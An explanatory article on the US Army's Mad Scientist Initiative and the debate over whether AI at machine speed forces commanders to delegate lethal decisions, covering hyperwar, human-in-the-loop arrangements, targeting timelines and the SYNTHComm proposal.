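# The US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative on AI, command and machine-speed decisions

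## What the Mad Scientist Initiative is and why it writes about machine-speed command

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a US Army programme that gathers ideas about future war from people inside and outside the Army. It is run by the intelligence staff (G-2) of a large Army headquarters. Much of the material on its blog, the Mad Scientist Laboratory, and its podcast, The Convergence, comes from guests. They are academics, company founders, serving and retired officers, and occasionally the Army's own analysts. Contributors to both often discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) may push fighting to machine speed, where sensing, deciding and acting happen too fast for a person to approve each step. They disagree about what a commander should do then.

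### History and organisation

The programme first ran from 2000 to 2010, according to GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army’s Mad Scientists?*, and ended because of the continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq. It belonged to Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), then the headquarters in charge of training soldiers and developing doctrine. TRADOC relaunched the initiative in 2015, after turning its attention back to the Army's longer-term future. The initiative held two conferences that year. TRADOC G-2's *Insights from 2015 Mad Scientist Conferences* describes them as part of the intelligence staff's continuing study of the "operational environment", the Army's term for the conditions in which it expects to fight.

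In early 2018 the team had five members, a mix of civil servants and contractors. Lee Grubbs, its director at the time, told GovCIO Media that he thought of it as a virtual think tank, because most of the knowledge the Army needed was outside the Defense Department. *Mad Scientist initiative helps illustrate 'realm of the possible'* (Suits, 2019) quotes Matt Santaspirt, an intelligence representative at Army Futures Command (the Army's modernisation headquarters). He said that the Army "always talks to itself" and that the team wanted to break out of the echo chamber. The team aimed to offer a range of possibilities, rather than a prediction, that would leave the Army "less wrong than our adversary".

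The team first held conferences, inviting about 125 people to each. The talks were unclassified and streamed live, and on average about 500 more people joined online. The team then summarized the talks for the blog. Soldier Systems' *Top 10 Takeaways from US Army’s Mad Scientist Initiative Meeting* reprints one of these summaries, a list from an April 2019 conference in Austin, Texas. One takeaway was the need for an officer corps that can work with AI decision tools and understands their limits.

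The blog dates from around the end of 2017. Staff wrote the early posts, but about five guests had joined them within two months, and Grubbs talked of recruiting a resident contrarian. The posts are numbered, and had reached 595 by October 2026. An editor's note introduces each guest, who may be an insider. In September 2026, for example, Kunal Chauhan, who is listed as the poster of recent entries, published *Sabotage as a Service* by Dorsel Boyer, an analyst in the headquarters' own G-2. A week earlier the guest was a retired colonel, Stefan Banach, with *Non-Kinetic Warfare and a Way Ahead*. The Initiative's podcast, *The Convergence*, works in much the same way, through interviews, and is described as offering "divergent viewpoints" and a challenge to assumptions.

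The Mad Scientist Initiative's contests bring in people it had not thought to invite. Its 2020 *Information Warfare Vignettes Writing Contest* was open to anyone. The rules allowed 500 words, barred classified or previously published work, and required government entrants to clear their text with their public affairs and security offices. Some contest entries also appear elsewhere, such as Wong's *Hell Divers* (2024), a white paper on asymmetric warfare that answered that year's public prompt. For 2025, the team planned a contest on great-power conflict whose results would feed into its autumn conference, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Mad Scientist Initiative advances goal to assess, analyze the operational environment*. The independent Small Wars Journal has helped spread the calls for ideas through its *Mad Scientists Initiative* page.

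The parent headquarters has since changed. TRADOC held its closing ceremony at Fort Eustis, Virginia, on 26 September 2025. *Turning the page* (Borgeson, 2025) treats that as the day TRADOC ended, but *TRADOC Inactivation Ceremony* (DVIDS, 2025), a caption from the military's media service, gives the official date as 2 October. The Army activated the successor, Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), in Austin that same day. T2COM combines TRADOC with Army Futures Command (MeriTalk, 2025). General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, said at the activation that it would cut redundancy and "reverse stagnation" (Borgeson, 2025, *Transformation and Training Command activated*). The blog moved to an address with T2COM's name in it and kept its numbering. Older links, such as those in an index of posts at the University of California, Santa Barbara, still carry TRADOC's name.

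### What standing a guest post has

A guest post on The Convergence is its author's opinion. The notes to *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025) end with the disclaimer that the views in the post "do not necessarily reflect those of the U.S. Department of Defense", the Army, Army Futures Command or TRADOC. *Generative AI* (2025), also on The Convergence, carries the same wording. A post may still agree with Army policy, but readers have to check the policy to establish that, because an official web address and a friendly editor's note aren't evidence of agreement.

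It is harder to say whether the posts change anything. The Army has claimed influence for the programme as a whole. The U.S. Army (2018) credited the 2017 conferences with helping to advance the Robotics and Autonomy Strategy and to develop the Multi-Domain Battle concept, an early version of its thinking about fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together. It also said the year's work had informed investment and modernisation priorities. According to GovCIO Media, an official TRADOC assessment of future warfare drew on papers and ideas from the initiative's experts. These accounts come from the Army and the team themselves, who credit conferences and a network of people. None of the accounts traces a passage of doctrine or the design of a wargame to a particular blog post. Santaspirt said in 2019 that the team presents its findings to senior leaders and that,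 if the right people hear them, some of it "might" show up later.

### Command, the loop and the human's place in it

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, with the staff and systems that support it. Shanahan (2024), in *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, starts from the standard definition, which rests on "authority and direction" by a designated commander. Army researchers McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) describe current C2 as linear, time-consuming and a product of the industrial era. They expect future commanders to face more streams of data and less reliable communications, and they warn that the Army may lose its edge if it keeps the old methods.

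The Army's approach to command and control is mission command, in which commanders state their intent and subordinates decide how to achieve it. C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019) traces the idea to a Prussian school of battle and describes it as trusting a commander to reach an objective without checking back with superiors. According to Army doctrine quoted in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, mission command depends on competent people at every level and on "mutual trust and shared understanding" among them.

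In an invented example, a battalion commander has told a company commander to keep enemy rocket launchers away from a river crossing. The company's drone spots a vehicle parked under some trees. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, described such decisions as a loop with four steps: observe, orient, decide, act (OODA). The drone's picture is the observation. Orienting means working out what the picture shows, so the staff compare the vehicle with known launchers, check where friendly units are and consider whether it might be a farmer's truck. The company commander then decides whether to fire and, if the answer is yes, a mortar team acts. The loop restarts when the drone takes another picture. Under mission command, the company commander can do all this without calling the battalion because the battalion commander's intent is already clear.

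Boyd was interested in competition. A side that completes its loop faster than the enemy can leaves the enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed. If the vehicle is a launcher, it may fire or drive off while the staff are still talking. James Giordano and Elise Annett argue on the blog, in *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), that AI now contributes to every step of Boyd's model by watching continuously, combining data from many sensors, predicting what will happen and, in some weapons, acting.

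How much of this the commander still controls depends on where the person stands in relation to the loop:

- With a human in the loop, software may label the vehicle a probable launcher and recommend a weapon, but nothing fires until the commander approves.
- With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by itself while the commander supervises and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system finds the vehicle, classifies it and fires, and nobody approves the shot or supervises it.

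A commander on the loop can stop the system only if there is time to see a reason to and act. Thirty seconds between the system's warning and its shot is enough to notice a red cross on the vehicle's roof, but half a second is too short to intervene. Giordano and Annett call the shrinking of that interval "cognitive compression". They say decisions in heavily contested places may have to come within seconds or fractions of a second, but this is their judgement about where warfare is heading, and they report no measurement of it.

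Mark Bailey, who chairs the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University, drew a further distinction, between automated and autonomous weapons, on The Convergence in August 2025. If a commander sets a gun to fire at anything that enters a marked patch of ground, Bailey calls the gun automated, because it doesn't select what ought to be a target. An autonomous weapon does, and its behaviour is harder to predict. Nobody approves the individual shot in either case, but the commander using the automated gun has decided in advance to fire on anything in that area, while the autonomous weapon's software identifies a particular vehicle as a target. So it matters what a commander has delegated to the weapon, as well as whether anyone is watching when it fires.

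US policy, as quoted in the notes to Bailey's episode, allows all of these arrangements. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve each shot, and according to a congressional primer in the same notes, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

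The question is peculiar for the Army because mission command already teaches commanders to delegate decisions. A battalion commander can let a captain decide what to do about the vehicle under the trees. The captain differs from a program in an obvious way, because he or she shares the commander's training and understands the purpose of the order, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to do the same. Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, told a 2019 symposium that mission command is "a management of trust". According to C4ISRNET's report, he also thought algorithms were already moving choice away from the individual.

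### The 2018 call for ideas about AI

On 10 October 2018, the initiative ran a public crowdsourcing exercise on how AI might change the future battlefield. Its summary gives the date without a year, but 2018 is fairly certain because the exercise used the blog, which did not exist in October 2017, and the U.S. Army's *Next exercise operationalizing AI for multi domain operations 2035* announces another round for "Monday, 12 November", which fell on a Monday in 2018.

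About 115 people took part, from military units, government agencies, technology companies, universities and elsewhere. The team sorted their submissions into takeaways that cut across every aspect of the battlefield and selected ideas grouped to support coming Army wargames on three subjects: intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; logistics; and C2. The blog published the results as post 95, *Takeaways Learned about the Future of the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*, with an information paper. The team said it intended the product for wargames, horizon scanning and framing later work on AI, but that doesn't show that a wargame used the ideas or that any of them held up in one.

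The 115 contributors were also self-selected: they followed the blog or its social media and cared enough about AI to write in. Their submissions show what interested people thought in 2018, but not what the Army's officers thought, let alone what would work in combat. The team's framing may also have influenced them. Its summary described AI as "enabling future warfare at machine speed" and disrupting battlefield rhythms built around people, which assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. The November round explicitly asked for unconventional ideas that challenge the status quo, and such a request tends to attract them.

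### Delegate, or decide faster

The Army's reports from its 2017 conferences already contained both sides of the later argument. The view from the Georgia Tech conference was that people teamed with AI would offer the best form of general intelligence for "supporting commanders on the future battlefield". The forecast from the conference with NASA's Langley Research Center was that the "fight after next" would set algorithm against algorithm. The two are compatible, but they imply different roles for the commander. A commander with AI support still makes the decision about the vehicle under the trees, but in a contest between algorithms, a commander who stops to make that decision may be the slowest part of the system.

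In February 2025, Ben Van Roo, who co-founded a company that sells generative AI to the Defense Department, discussed on The Convergence how the technology could shorten the path from observation to action. This included the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The time saved could give the commander longer to think, or it could be used to fire sooner. If an enemy uses it to fire sooner, taking longer to think becomes riskier.

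Some contributors expect that pressure to prevail, including those who foresee "hyperwar", in which people are almost absent from the decision cycle. Others want AI to sort, predict and recommend while a person makes the decision. SYNTHComm, Giordano and Annett's 2026 proposal for commanding people and AI systems together, is meant to preserve human intent and accountability at machine speed. The two groups disagree about whether machine speed forces commanders to delegate decisions to machines or whether AI can make commanders fast enough to keep making them.

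## The case that machine speed requires commanders to delegate

The Mad Scientist Initiative got the idea that commanders will have to hand decisions to machines from "On Hyperwar", a July 2017 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, wrote the article. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the vignettes in "On Hyperwar", in which swarms of autonomous weapons manoeuvre, find weak points in their targets and attack on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace without waiting for a person to decide.

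The word "hyperwar" goes back at least to the Second World War, when it meant fighting in several theatres at once, according to MeriTalk. Allen and Husain used it instead for a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, according to a definition quoted by the American Security Project. Hyperwar is fast partly because machines make each decision more quickly and partly because they can make many at once. A human staff works through a handful of targets at a time, whereas software can work on hundreds. People would supply broad direction and little else. In a later article, Husain and Allen called the main result "the minimization of human decision-making" in most of the processes that war has traditionally required.

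Allen and Husain were making a forecast and gave no measurements to support it. Their August 2018 follow-up for the U.S. Naval Institute said hyperwar would unfold "at speeds we cannot fully anticipate". In *AI Will Change War* (2021), they still expected automation to eventually reduce human control over most decisions, but also wanted the United States to adopt safer AI that could explain its outputs.

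### The hyperactive battlefield

TRADOC's intelligence staff took up the idea about three months after "On Hyperwar" appeared, in *An Advanced Engagement Battlespace* (2017), published by Small Wars Journal. This was the Mad Scientist Initiative's own paper, so it carries more institutional weight than a guest post, though it is a forecast and sets no doctrine. It credits Allen and Husain and lists the other names then in use. Participants in Unified Quest, a series of Army events on future war, had described a "hyperactive battlefield" on which technology makes operations much faster, more intense and more lethal. Army and Marine Corps planners had talked of a "compressed battlefield". The staff adopted none of these names and wrote about "advanced engagements".

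Lasers, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks arrive faster than a person can react, so the staff expected defenders to automate more and more of their decisions and to make some of them fully autonomous. Attackers, by contrast, have to plan and synchronise carefully beforehand, because moving exposes them to sensors and long-range fire. The paper concludes that the OODA loop will differ between attackers and defenders. If that is right, defending commanders face the most pressure to delegate, while an attacking commander may still have hours to think.

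Some weapons already in service work this way. According to the Hoover Institution, the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that protects ships, and the Army's Patriot air defence system can both engage targets without further human action once a crew has switched them on and allowed it. Neither contains AI in the modern sense. The Hoover Institution also acknowledges that older autonomous systems have made catastrophic mistakes, which is a reason for caution.

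A newer case is Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone, which is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* defends this design on humanitarian grounds, arguing that when a great many drones arrive together, requiring approval for each shot can get more soldiers and civilians killed than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under preset rules. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 allows for such systems in time-critical defence. The humanitarian argument may be the best one for delegation, because it challenges the assumption that human approval is always the cautious option. It works best for objects flying at the defender, though. A parked vehicle that may be a rocket launcher or a farmer's truck is much harder to judge, and there is usually more time to decide.

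The 2017 paper's second argument for delegation concerns communications. Both sides will attack each other's networks, and units will sometimes switch off their own radios to hide. A commander's original intent will quickly go out of date, and the commander may have no way to send a new one. The staff therefore suggested that "conditions command" might eventually supersede mission command. Under it, a unit acts when it recognises that certain conditions exist, without asking headquarters to confirm or refine the mission. The staff were writing about units of soldiers, but a programmer can also write down a list of conditions that trigger an action, which makes the step from delegating to a captain to delegating to software look smaller.

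The staff didn't settle how far commanders should delegate. They reported Allen and Husain's hope for "infinite distributed command and control capacity", with AI making up for human lapses in speed, attention and diligence, but also the opposing opinion that only human judgement can create military art. They also thought that fast engagements would do little to shorten wars. Some decision cycles might shrink to milliseconds while the campaign dragged on, because neither of two evenly matched opponents could exploit a success for long. So even on this account, the case for delegating covers the engagement itself, and the commander of a campaign still has time for the larger decisions.

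### Where the time goes

The sensor-to-shooter timeline is the time from detecting a target to firing on it. In between, a person or machine has to identify the target, locate it precisely enough to hit, choose a weapon and approve the shot. Without AI, every stage of targeting needs human input. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff treat the time this takes as the problem to solve.

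The example below returns to the vehicle under the trees and gives an invented time for each step, measured from when the vehicle first appears in the drone's video.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the vehicle in the video | 3 minutes | 1 second |
| Identify it as a launcher | 6 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Locate it precisely | 3 minutes | 1 second |
| Choose a weapon | 4 minutes | 1 second |
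| Approve the shot | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Fire | 2 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Total | 19 minutes | 70 seconds |

Without AI, the company commander's approval takes 1 minute out of 19, or about 5% of the total. AI cuts the other steps from 18 minutes to 10 seconds, so the one-minute approval becomes about 86% of the new 70-second total.

The company commander's approval takes a minute in both columns, but it accounts for far more of the total time in the second. In the first column, dropping the approval saves 1 minute in 19, and hardly anyone would think that worth the risk. In the second, it cuts the total from 70 seconds to 10, making the chain seven times faster. Further improvements to the software barely help, because even instantaneous software can't bring the total below a minute. (Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits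 the speed of the whole.) Anyone who wants a faster chain will therefore start to consider shortening or removing the commander's approval.

Whether the last 60 seconds matter depends on the target. If the launcher's crew needs 5 minutes to fire and drive off, 70 seconds is fast enough to keep the commander's approval. If a drone will arrive in 20 seconds, waiting for approval makes the defence useless. The commander could also shorten the approval, for example by starting to review the video while the software is still working out the location, or by approving a group of targets together.

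Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. In the example, the total would then be 15 seconds, with the person accounting for a third of it. A commander could reject an obvious mistake in five seconds but could hardly work out whether a partly hidden vehicle is a launcher, so a commander who had only the minimum would be relying on the software's identification.

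### What exercises and operations have shown about speed

A reported cut in the sensor-to-shooter timeline means little unless one knows when timing started and stopped, whether anybody was jamming the network, and what older procedure the baseline came from. A rehearsed shot at a known target on a test range is very different from a first shot at an unexpected one.

The Army's recent tests involve Next Generation C2, software that puts a division's data on a shared network. At Ivy Sting 1, a live-fire event in 2025, it connected headquarters, artillery crews and autonomous systems, according to a text from the defence company Anduril that Soldier Systems published. On speed, Anduril boasts there that it and its partners delivered the system in two months, but this development time doesn't show how soon a gun fired after a sensor found something. The plan was to extend the software from artillery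 to supply, aviation and medical evacuation, and to run it at scale in May 2026 at Ivy Mass. That event was to be the dress rehearsal for that July's round of Project Convergence, a series of large military experiments.

The 25th Infantry Division's artillery has also been feeding sensor data into a common picture of the battlefield. According to Soldier Systems, before forward observers can confidently share information about a possible target, the commander has to assess which signals the enemy may be sending to disrupt the mission. A sensor-to-shooter time that starts only at detection may leave out this work, although the shot depends on it.

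Army leaders want the speed in any case. Major General Bernard Harrington, who commands the 7th Infantry Division, told reporters in July 2026 that the Army needs to make sense of what its sensors see and "quickly push it to the best shooter", as Warrior Maven's *Army Integrates Advanced Agentic AI Into Command and Control Technology* reports. The 2017 paper used almost the same phrase, "any sensor / best shooter", for a design with as few links as possible between the two. Harrington was describing a requirement, and his remark doesn't show that the Army has met it.

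The fighting over Iran in 2026 shows more about the human's role. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift large amounts of data in seconds. He also said that people always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. This roughly matches the second column of the table, where fast analysis is followed by a person's approval. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, was a key reason the forces could keep up such a high tempo of targeting.

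A high tempo is easy to confuse with a short timeline. Ten officers who each take a minute to approve a target can together approve 600 an hour, but each target still waits a minute. The number of strikes in a campaign can therefore rise a long way with people still in the loop. The pressure to remove them comes from the short time available to strike a single urgent target.

The US targeting process also begins before any sensor finds anything. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate then turns to satellite imagery, according to Defense One (2026), which follows an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. Defense One adds that Maven could already combine data and assess bomb damage before large language models existed. Claude, Anthropic's language model, came later and mainly helps the operator coordinate the other components. It does not directly recommend targets.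 Much of the time AI has saved so far therefore comes from software that sorts and matches data, and the commander still decides the purpose of the effort.

### The opponent who delegates

Competition also puts pressure on commanders to delegate. If one side removes the human approval step, the side that keeps it may lose its launchers, guns and headquarters before it is ready to fire. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* says that human review can then be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". It also questions whether the people supposedly in the loop always contribute anything. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen delays the decision without adding any judgement.

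Some senior US military and defence leaders have used a version of this argument. According to a congressional primer quoted in the notes to Bailey's episode of The Convergence, they think the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Rivals can reason the same way about the United States, so each side has a reason to develop the weapons if it expects the other to.

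The argument depends on an opponent who can do this, but most of the evidence is about what opponents want. In early 2018 MeriTalk reported that Russia was among the countries working on hyperwar, and speakers on a panel at a defence conference in San Diego urged the United States to keep up. A country working on a capability may be far from having it. The 2017 Small Wars Journal paper gives an example from the 1970s, when Russian military theorists imagined "reconnaissance / strike complexes", networks that would find targets and hit them quickly with precise weapons. The Americans fielded them first, while the Russians, in the paper's word, watched "enviously". An analyst in 1980 who read only the Soviet theory would have correctly predicted how warfare would change, but would have wrongly expected the Soviets to get there first.

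Convincing evidence that a rival can fight at machine speed would show its systems repeatedly choosing and hitting the right targets while an enemy jams, hides and sets out decoys. Octopus is closer to that kind of evidence than any strategy document, but it belongs to Ukraine and has a narrow job. The Cipher Brief article that describes Octopus also says full autonomy remains rare and most systems still have an operator in or on the loop.

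Winning also takes more than speed. According to the 2017 paper, the advantage between equal opponents would go to the side that is better integrated and makes "better and faster decisions". An army that removes its approval step and then shells farm trucks acts faster, but it wastes ammunition and shows the enemy where its guns are.

### Delegating under supervision

Michael Brodka, an Army intelligence major, made the case again in July 2026 in "By Algorithm or Order", an article in the Army journal *Military Review*. He wrote it outside the Mad Scientist Initiative. The article argues that the Army's targeting doctrine still moves at a human pace while China and Russia pursue AI-enabled warfare at machine speed, according to a summary by Prosthetic Gods' *War at Machine-Speed*, a podcast that interviewed him. Brodka calls the difference a "velocity gap". To close it, he wants the Army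 to change its doctrine, organisations and training so that it can use lethal autonomous weapons under lawful human-on-the-loop control.

Brodka stops well short of Allen and Husain's hyperwar, because his commander can still halt the system. But halting it also takes time, so for his arrangement to work at the speeds that make it necessary, the commander must exercise most control before the fight.

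In *Untying the OODA Loop*, an article for the Army War College's online journal, White (2026) describes what delegation might involve. White thinks AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line, "Predict-Act", in which a system forecasts an event and acts as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold. The commander's job is then to choose the threshold, stress-test the algorithms and install automatic circuit-breakers that halt them.

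Choosing the threshold is a serious command decision. Suppose a commander allows the system to fire at anything it rates at least 95% likely to be a launcher, and its ratings are accurate. Among 200 vehicles rated at exactly 95%, about ten will not be launchers. A higher threshold spares more trucks but lets more launchers escape. Lowrance and colleagues tie the amount of human oversight to the risk the commander will accept, which involves a similar trade-off.

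All of this assumes that the percentages can be trusted, and White gives reasons to doubt them. An enemy can deceive a predictive system, for instance by using decoys to raise its confidence. The system's training data may lack rare events. Two opposing systems can also react to each other and escalate a crisis before anyone on either side has chosen to. Circuit-breakers are meant to prevent that escalation, but one that trips too easily gives the advantage back to the enemy.

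Commanders would be making these choices with little policy to guide them. US policy permits lethal autonomous weapons, but a brigade commander can't work out from that permission when to switch one on. In a monograph on these weapons, Deveraux (2026) identifies their employment as a gap in Pentagon policy and offers a framework for filling it, with certification as one of its pillars.

### Crifasi's limits

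Jesse Crifasi accepts much of the case for delegation, which makes him a useful check on it. His author page at Small Wars Journal describes him as a former Army field artillery warrant officer with nearly thirty years' experience in targeting and related work. In *Targeting at Machine Speed*, Crifasi (2025) calls time the most compelling measure of whether AI helps targeting. He wants the Army to build AI into all four phases of its standard targeting method (decide, detect, deliver and assess).

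His article, which also appears in the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2026), describes a use for AI in each phase. Game theory and decision trees can help a staff work out what the enemy may do and which targets matter most. Pattern recognition can find those targets in the sensor data. Optimisation software can match weapons to targets and time the shots, and clustering models can help estimate the damage afterwards.

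Crifasi then draws on a *Naval Engineers Journal* study of AI methods for targeting, several of which proved unsuitable. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other, gave answers that nobody could explain. He considers that a "legal showstopper", because a commander is personally responsible for judging whether a strike is militarily necessary and proportionate, and can't meet that responsibility by relying on an unexplained output. Naïve Bayes, a simple statistical method, was unsuitable because it treats facts such as speed, altitude and heading as independent, while an aircraft coming in to attack may change all three together.

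A further obstacle is that advanced neural networks need large sets of labelled examples, which units in the field often don't have. This is a problem for Crifasi's own recommendation to use deep learning for detection, since deep learning relies on such networks. Software will probably recognise common equipment in familiar surroundings well before it can recognise a modified launcher under a camouflage net.

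Crifasi also warned that a general-purpose language model would miss the Army's meaning of "destroy" unless someone trained it on doctrine and on the effects of munitions. In Army targeting, to destroy a target means to stop it from performing its main function for the rest of the mission. He was writing about the off-the-shelf models of 2025. This is probably the most outdated of the limits he described, because anyone can now give a far stronger model the manual, but the legal objection doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

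Crifasi concludes that doctrine must specify the points at which a person has to intervene, and that commanders must remain the "final arbiters of lethal force". He calls this keeping a human on the loop, as do Brodka's podcast hosts. But most writers would say that a commander with the final say over lethal force is in the loop, and the commander's minute in the invented example would remain. Crifasi asks whether AI can make targeting faster and more reliable while human oversight preserves accountability, and says the Army has yet to answer.

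## The case that AI should support commanders who still decide

A commander can keep the final decision and still act much sooner if AI speeds up the work around it. In the invented targeting example, approval took only one of the original 19 minutes. Better AI may also make a commander's judgement more valuable. "Prediction and Judgment", an academic paper excerpted on the website OODA Loop, treats modern AI as a better, faster and cheaper form of statistical prediction, and argues that this makes humans more important in war.

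Even software that makes predictions easily can't determine which outcomes a commander should want. Suppose it compares two plans for getting a battalion across a river. Plan A has an 80% chance of success but destroys a village's only bridge, while plan B has a 65% chance and leaves the bridge standing. Plan A is better only if losing the bridge matters less than 15% as much as getting across. The software can supply the probabilities, but the commander has to decide how much the bridge matters, because no sensor can measure that.

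AI can help such a commander by sorting information, advising on or testing a plan, and carrying out tasks within limits the commander has set.

### Sorting information

Headquarters can receive far more reports than a commander has time to read. *Lessons From the Watch Floor for the AI Era* (Marquita and Wiley, 2026) discusses how watch officers pick out the few a commander needs, and how much of that triage AI could take over. Jason Marquita did this work in Kabul and on the Pentagon's round-the-clock watch floor.

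Triage software groups duplicate reports and puts the urgent ones on top, and the commander decides what they mean and what to do. This saves reading time. If 300 reports arrive in an hour and each takes 30 seconds to read, one officer needs two and a half hours to read them all. If the software passes on 20, the officer needs ten minutes.

In 2025, Ben Van Roo proposed on The Convergence that soldiers be able to put plain-language questions to the Army's own library on enemy equipment and tactics. A company commander could then ask how far a certain launcher can shoot, rather than spend time searching a manual. He thought generative AI was most useful when it plugged into existing systems and processes.

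Sorting, which looks like the safest of the three jobs, can take decisions away from a commander without anyone noticing. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) warns that when software ranks, frames and narrows information, it constrains the judgement of the person who formally decides. If the software ranks a report of refugees on the road 200th, the commander never hears of them and so makes no decision about them. A staff can guard against this by reading a random sample of what the software left out, though this takes back some of the time the software saved.

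### Advising on a plan and testing it

Software can also draft "courses of action", the Army's term for the candidate plans a staff presents to its commander. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action, and sees a chance to speed up operations and reduce the mental load on commanders and staffs. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe a similar US Air Force trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, in which an AI system was assigned to build courses of action.

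Using AI to draft plans gives the staff more time to compare them. The commander still picks a plan, changes it or rejects them all.

Testing a plan in software may save much more time than anything in the targeting example, and it happens well before anyone has to decide whether to fire. Major General Denise McPhail, who commands the Army's network enterprise, said in May 2026 that the service could benefit from a digital twin, a working software copy of a real system. Commanders could use it to find network outages and other pitfalls in hours or days rather than months, according to Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*.

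An adviser can also ask questions instead of giving answers. War Room (2024) describes how the Army War College brought an AI adviser called AIeSA, designed to ask its user the right questions, into a seminar. In the river example, such an adviser might ask what happens to the crossing if the launchers in the wood are decoys. This could help against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, because a commander has to think to answer a question but not to approve a recommendation. Answering also takes time, so this kind of adviser suits planning better than a fight already under way.

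The political scientist James Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that AI can't effectively or reliably complement human understanding in command and control, let alone replace it. He published this before ChatGPT existed, and AI has since become a far more capable planner. But a more capable model can still be wrong about what a commander values, and the mistake is harder to spot in a well-written plan.

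Neil Thurgood, a retired lieutenant general, told the symposium where McPhail spoke that AI is there to assist the commander, not to replace him. He also said that decision speed will define future conflicts, Lacdan reports. These views are compatible only while a commander assisted by AI can decide fast enough.

### Carrying out tasks within limits

The machine's biggest role is to act without approval for each action, within limits that a person has set. In the river example, the battalion commander might send 12 drones to search four squares of woodland until dusk. The drones divide up the ground, fly around jamming and follow any vehicle that moves, but they may not leave the squares or fire. The commander has decided the area, duration and purpose of the search, and still decides whether to shoot.

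Letting drones change their routes without approval saves officers time. If each drone changes its route five times an hour and each change takes a minute to approve, twelve drones would take up an officer's entire hour. Few people would insist that an officer approve every change.

This looks a lot like mission command, and it is also close to the case for delegation. If the commander changes "may not fire" to "may fire at launchers", the arrangement becomes the supervised autonomy that Brodka wants. To tell who decides, one therefore needs to know what the machine's limits allow, not just that it has them.

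### Many loops at once

Giordano and Annett's post 595, *The Evolution of the Loop*, is about how command changes when machines take part in every phase of the OODA loop. They argue that older technology mostly gave commanders more information, whereas AI does some of the thinking.

In the river example, a drone watches the wood all day, so observation never stops. Software helps with orienting by matching the drone's video with radio intercepts and recognising a pattern typical of launchers. A predictive model informs the decision by estimating that the crew will fire within ten minutes and recommending a strike. A second drone has already moved to keep the vehicle in view, an action that produces new observations before the company commander has decided anything. Giordano and Annett conclude that the separate stages are merging into one continuous cycle across a network of people and machines.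 They describe the next generation of drones as "nodes" in that network and think their importance lies in how they communicate and adapt together.

They also expect commanders to deal less with single decisions and more with systems that run many connected decision cycles almost at once. This makes cognitive compression, the loss of time to intervene, worse than it would be with any one system alone. Suppose an officer needs eight seconds to look at an alert and decide whether to intervene, and each system acts 20 seconds after its alert. With one alert, the officer has 12 seconds to spare. If five arrive together, the officer finishes the second check after 16 seconds and the third after 24, when all five systems have already acted. Three of them have therefore acted without a completed check, although the officer could have supervised any one of them alone.

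### How SYNTHComm would work

Giordano and Annett's remedy is SYNTHComm, which the blog's editor presents as a way to reconcile mission command with machine speed.

*Synthesized Command & Control*, which the same two authors published in Breaking Defense in May 2026, describes the mechanism. It rejects the usual reassurance that a person will approve every lethal strike, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets before that person decides. In the river example, the company commander could approve or refuse a strike on the vehicle under the trees, but the software would already have sent the only armed drone there instead of to the road. Having a person approve every earlier step too would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

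They therefore want commanders to build their intent into the software beforehand as constraints, weights and rules for adjusting how freely the system may act. For the crossing, a constraint might forbid firing within 300 metres of the village. A weight might make driving launchers out of range count for more than destroying them. An adjustment rule might bring the drones home if their radio link fails for two minutes.

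The article expresses the idea in the language of signal processing. It writes the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where the frequency f stands for how often something changes. The commander's intent and the policy limits change slowly, so they have low frequencies, while reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each part shows in what the system does, and S(f) is the resulting behaviour. If W works like an ordinary filter, then:

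S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

An audio equaliser does the same when it keeps the bass and turns down the treble. A weight of 1 at low frequencies leaves the commander's purpose unchanged, while a weight of 0.2 at high frequencies reduces the system's quick reactions to a fifth. In an air attack, the weight on quick reactions might rise to 0.9 so that the defences can respond freely.

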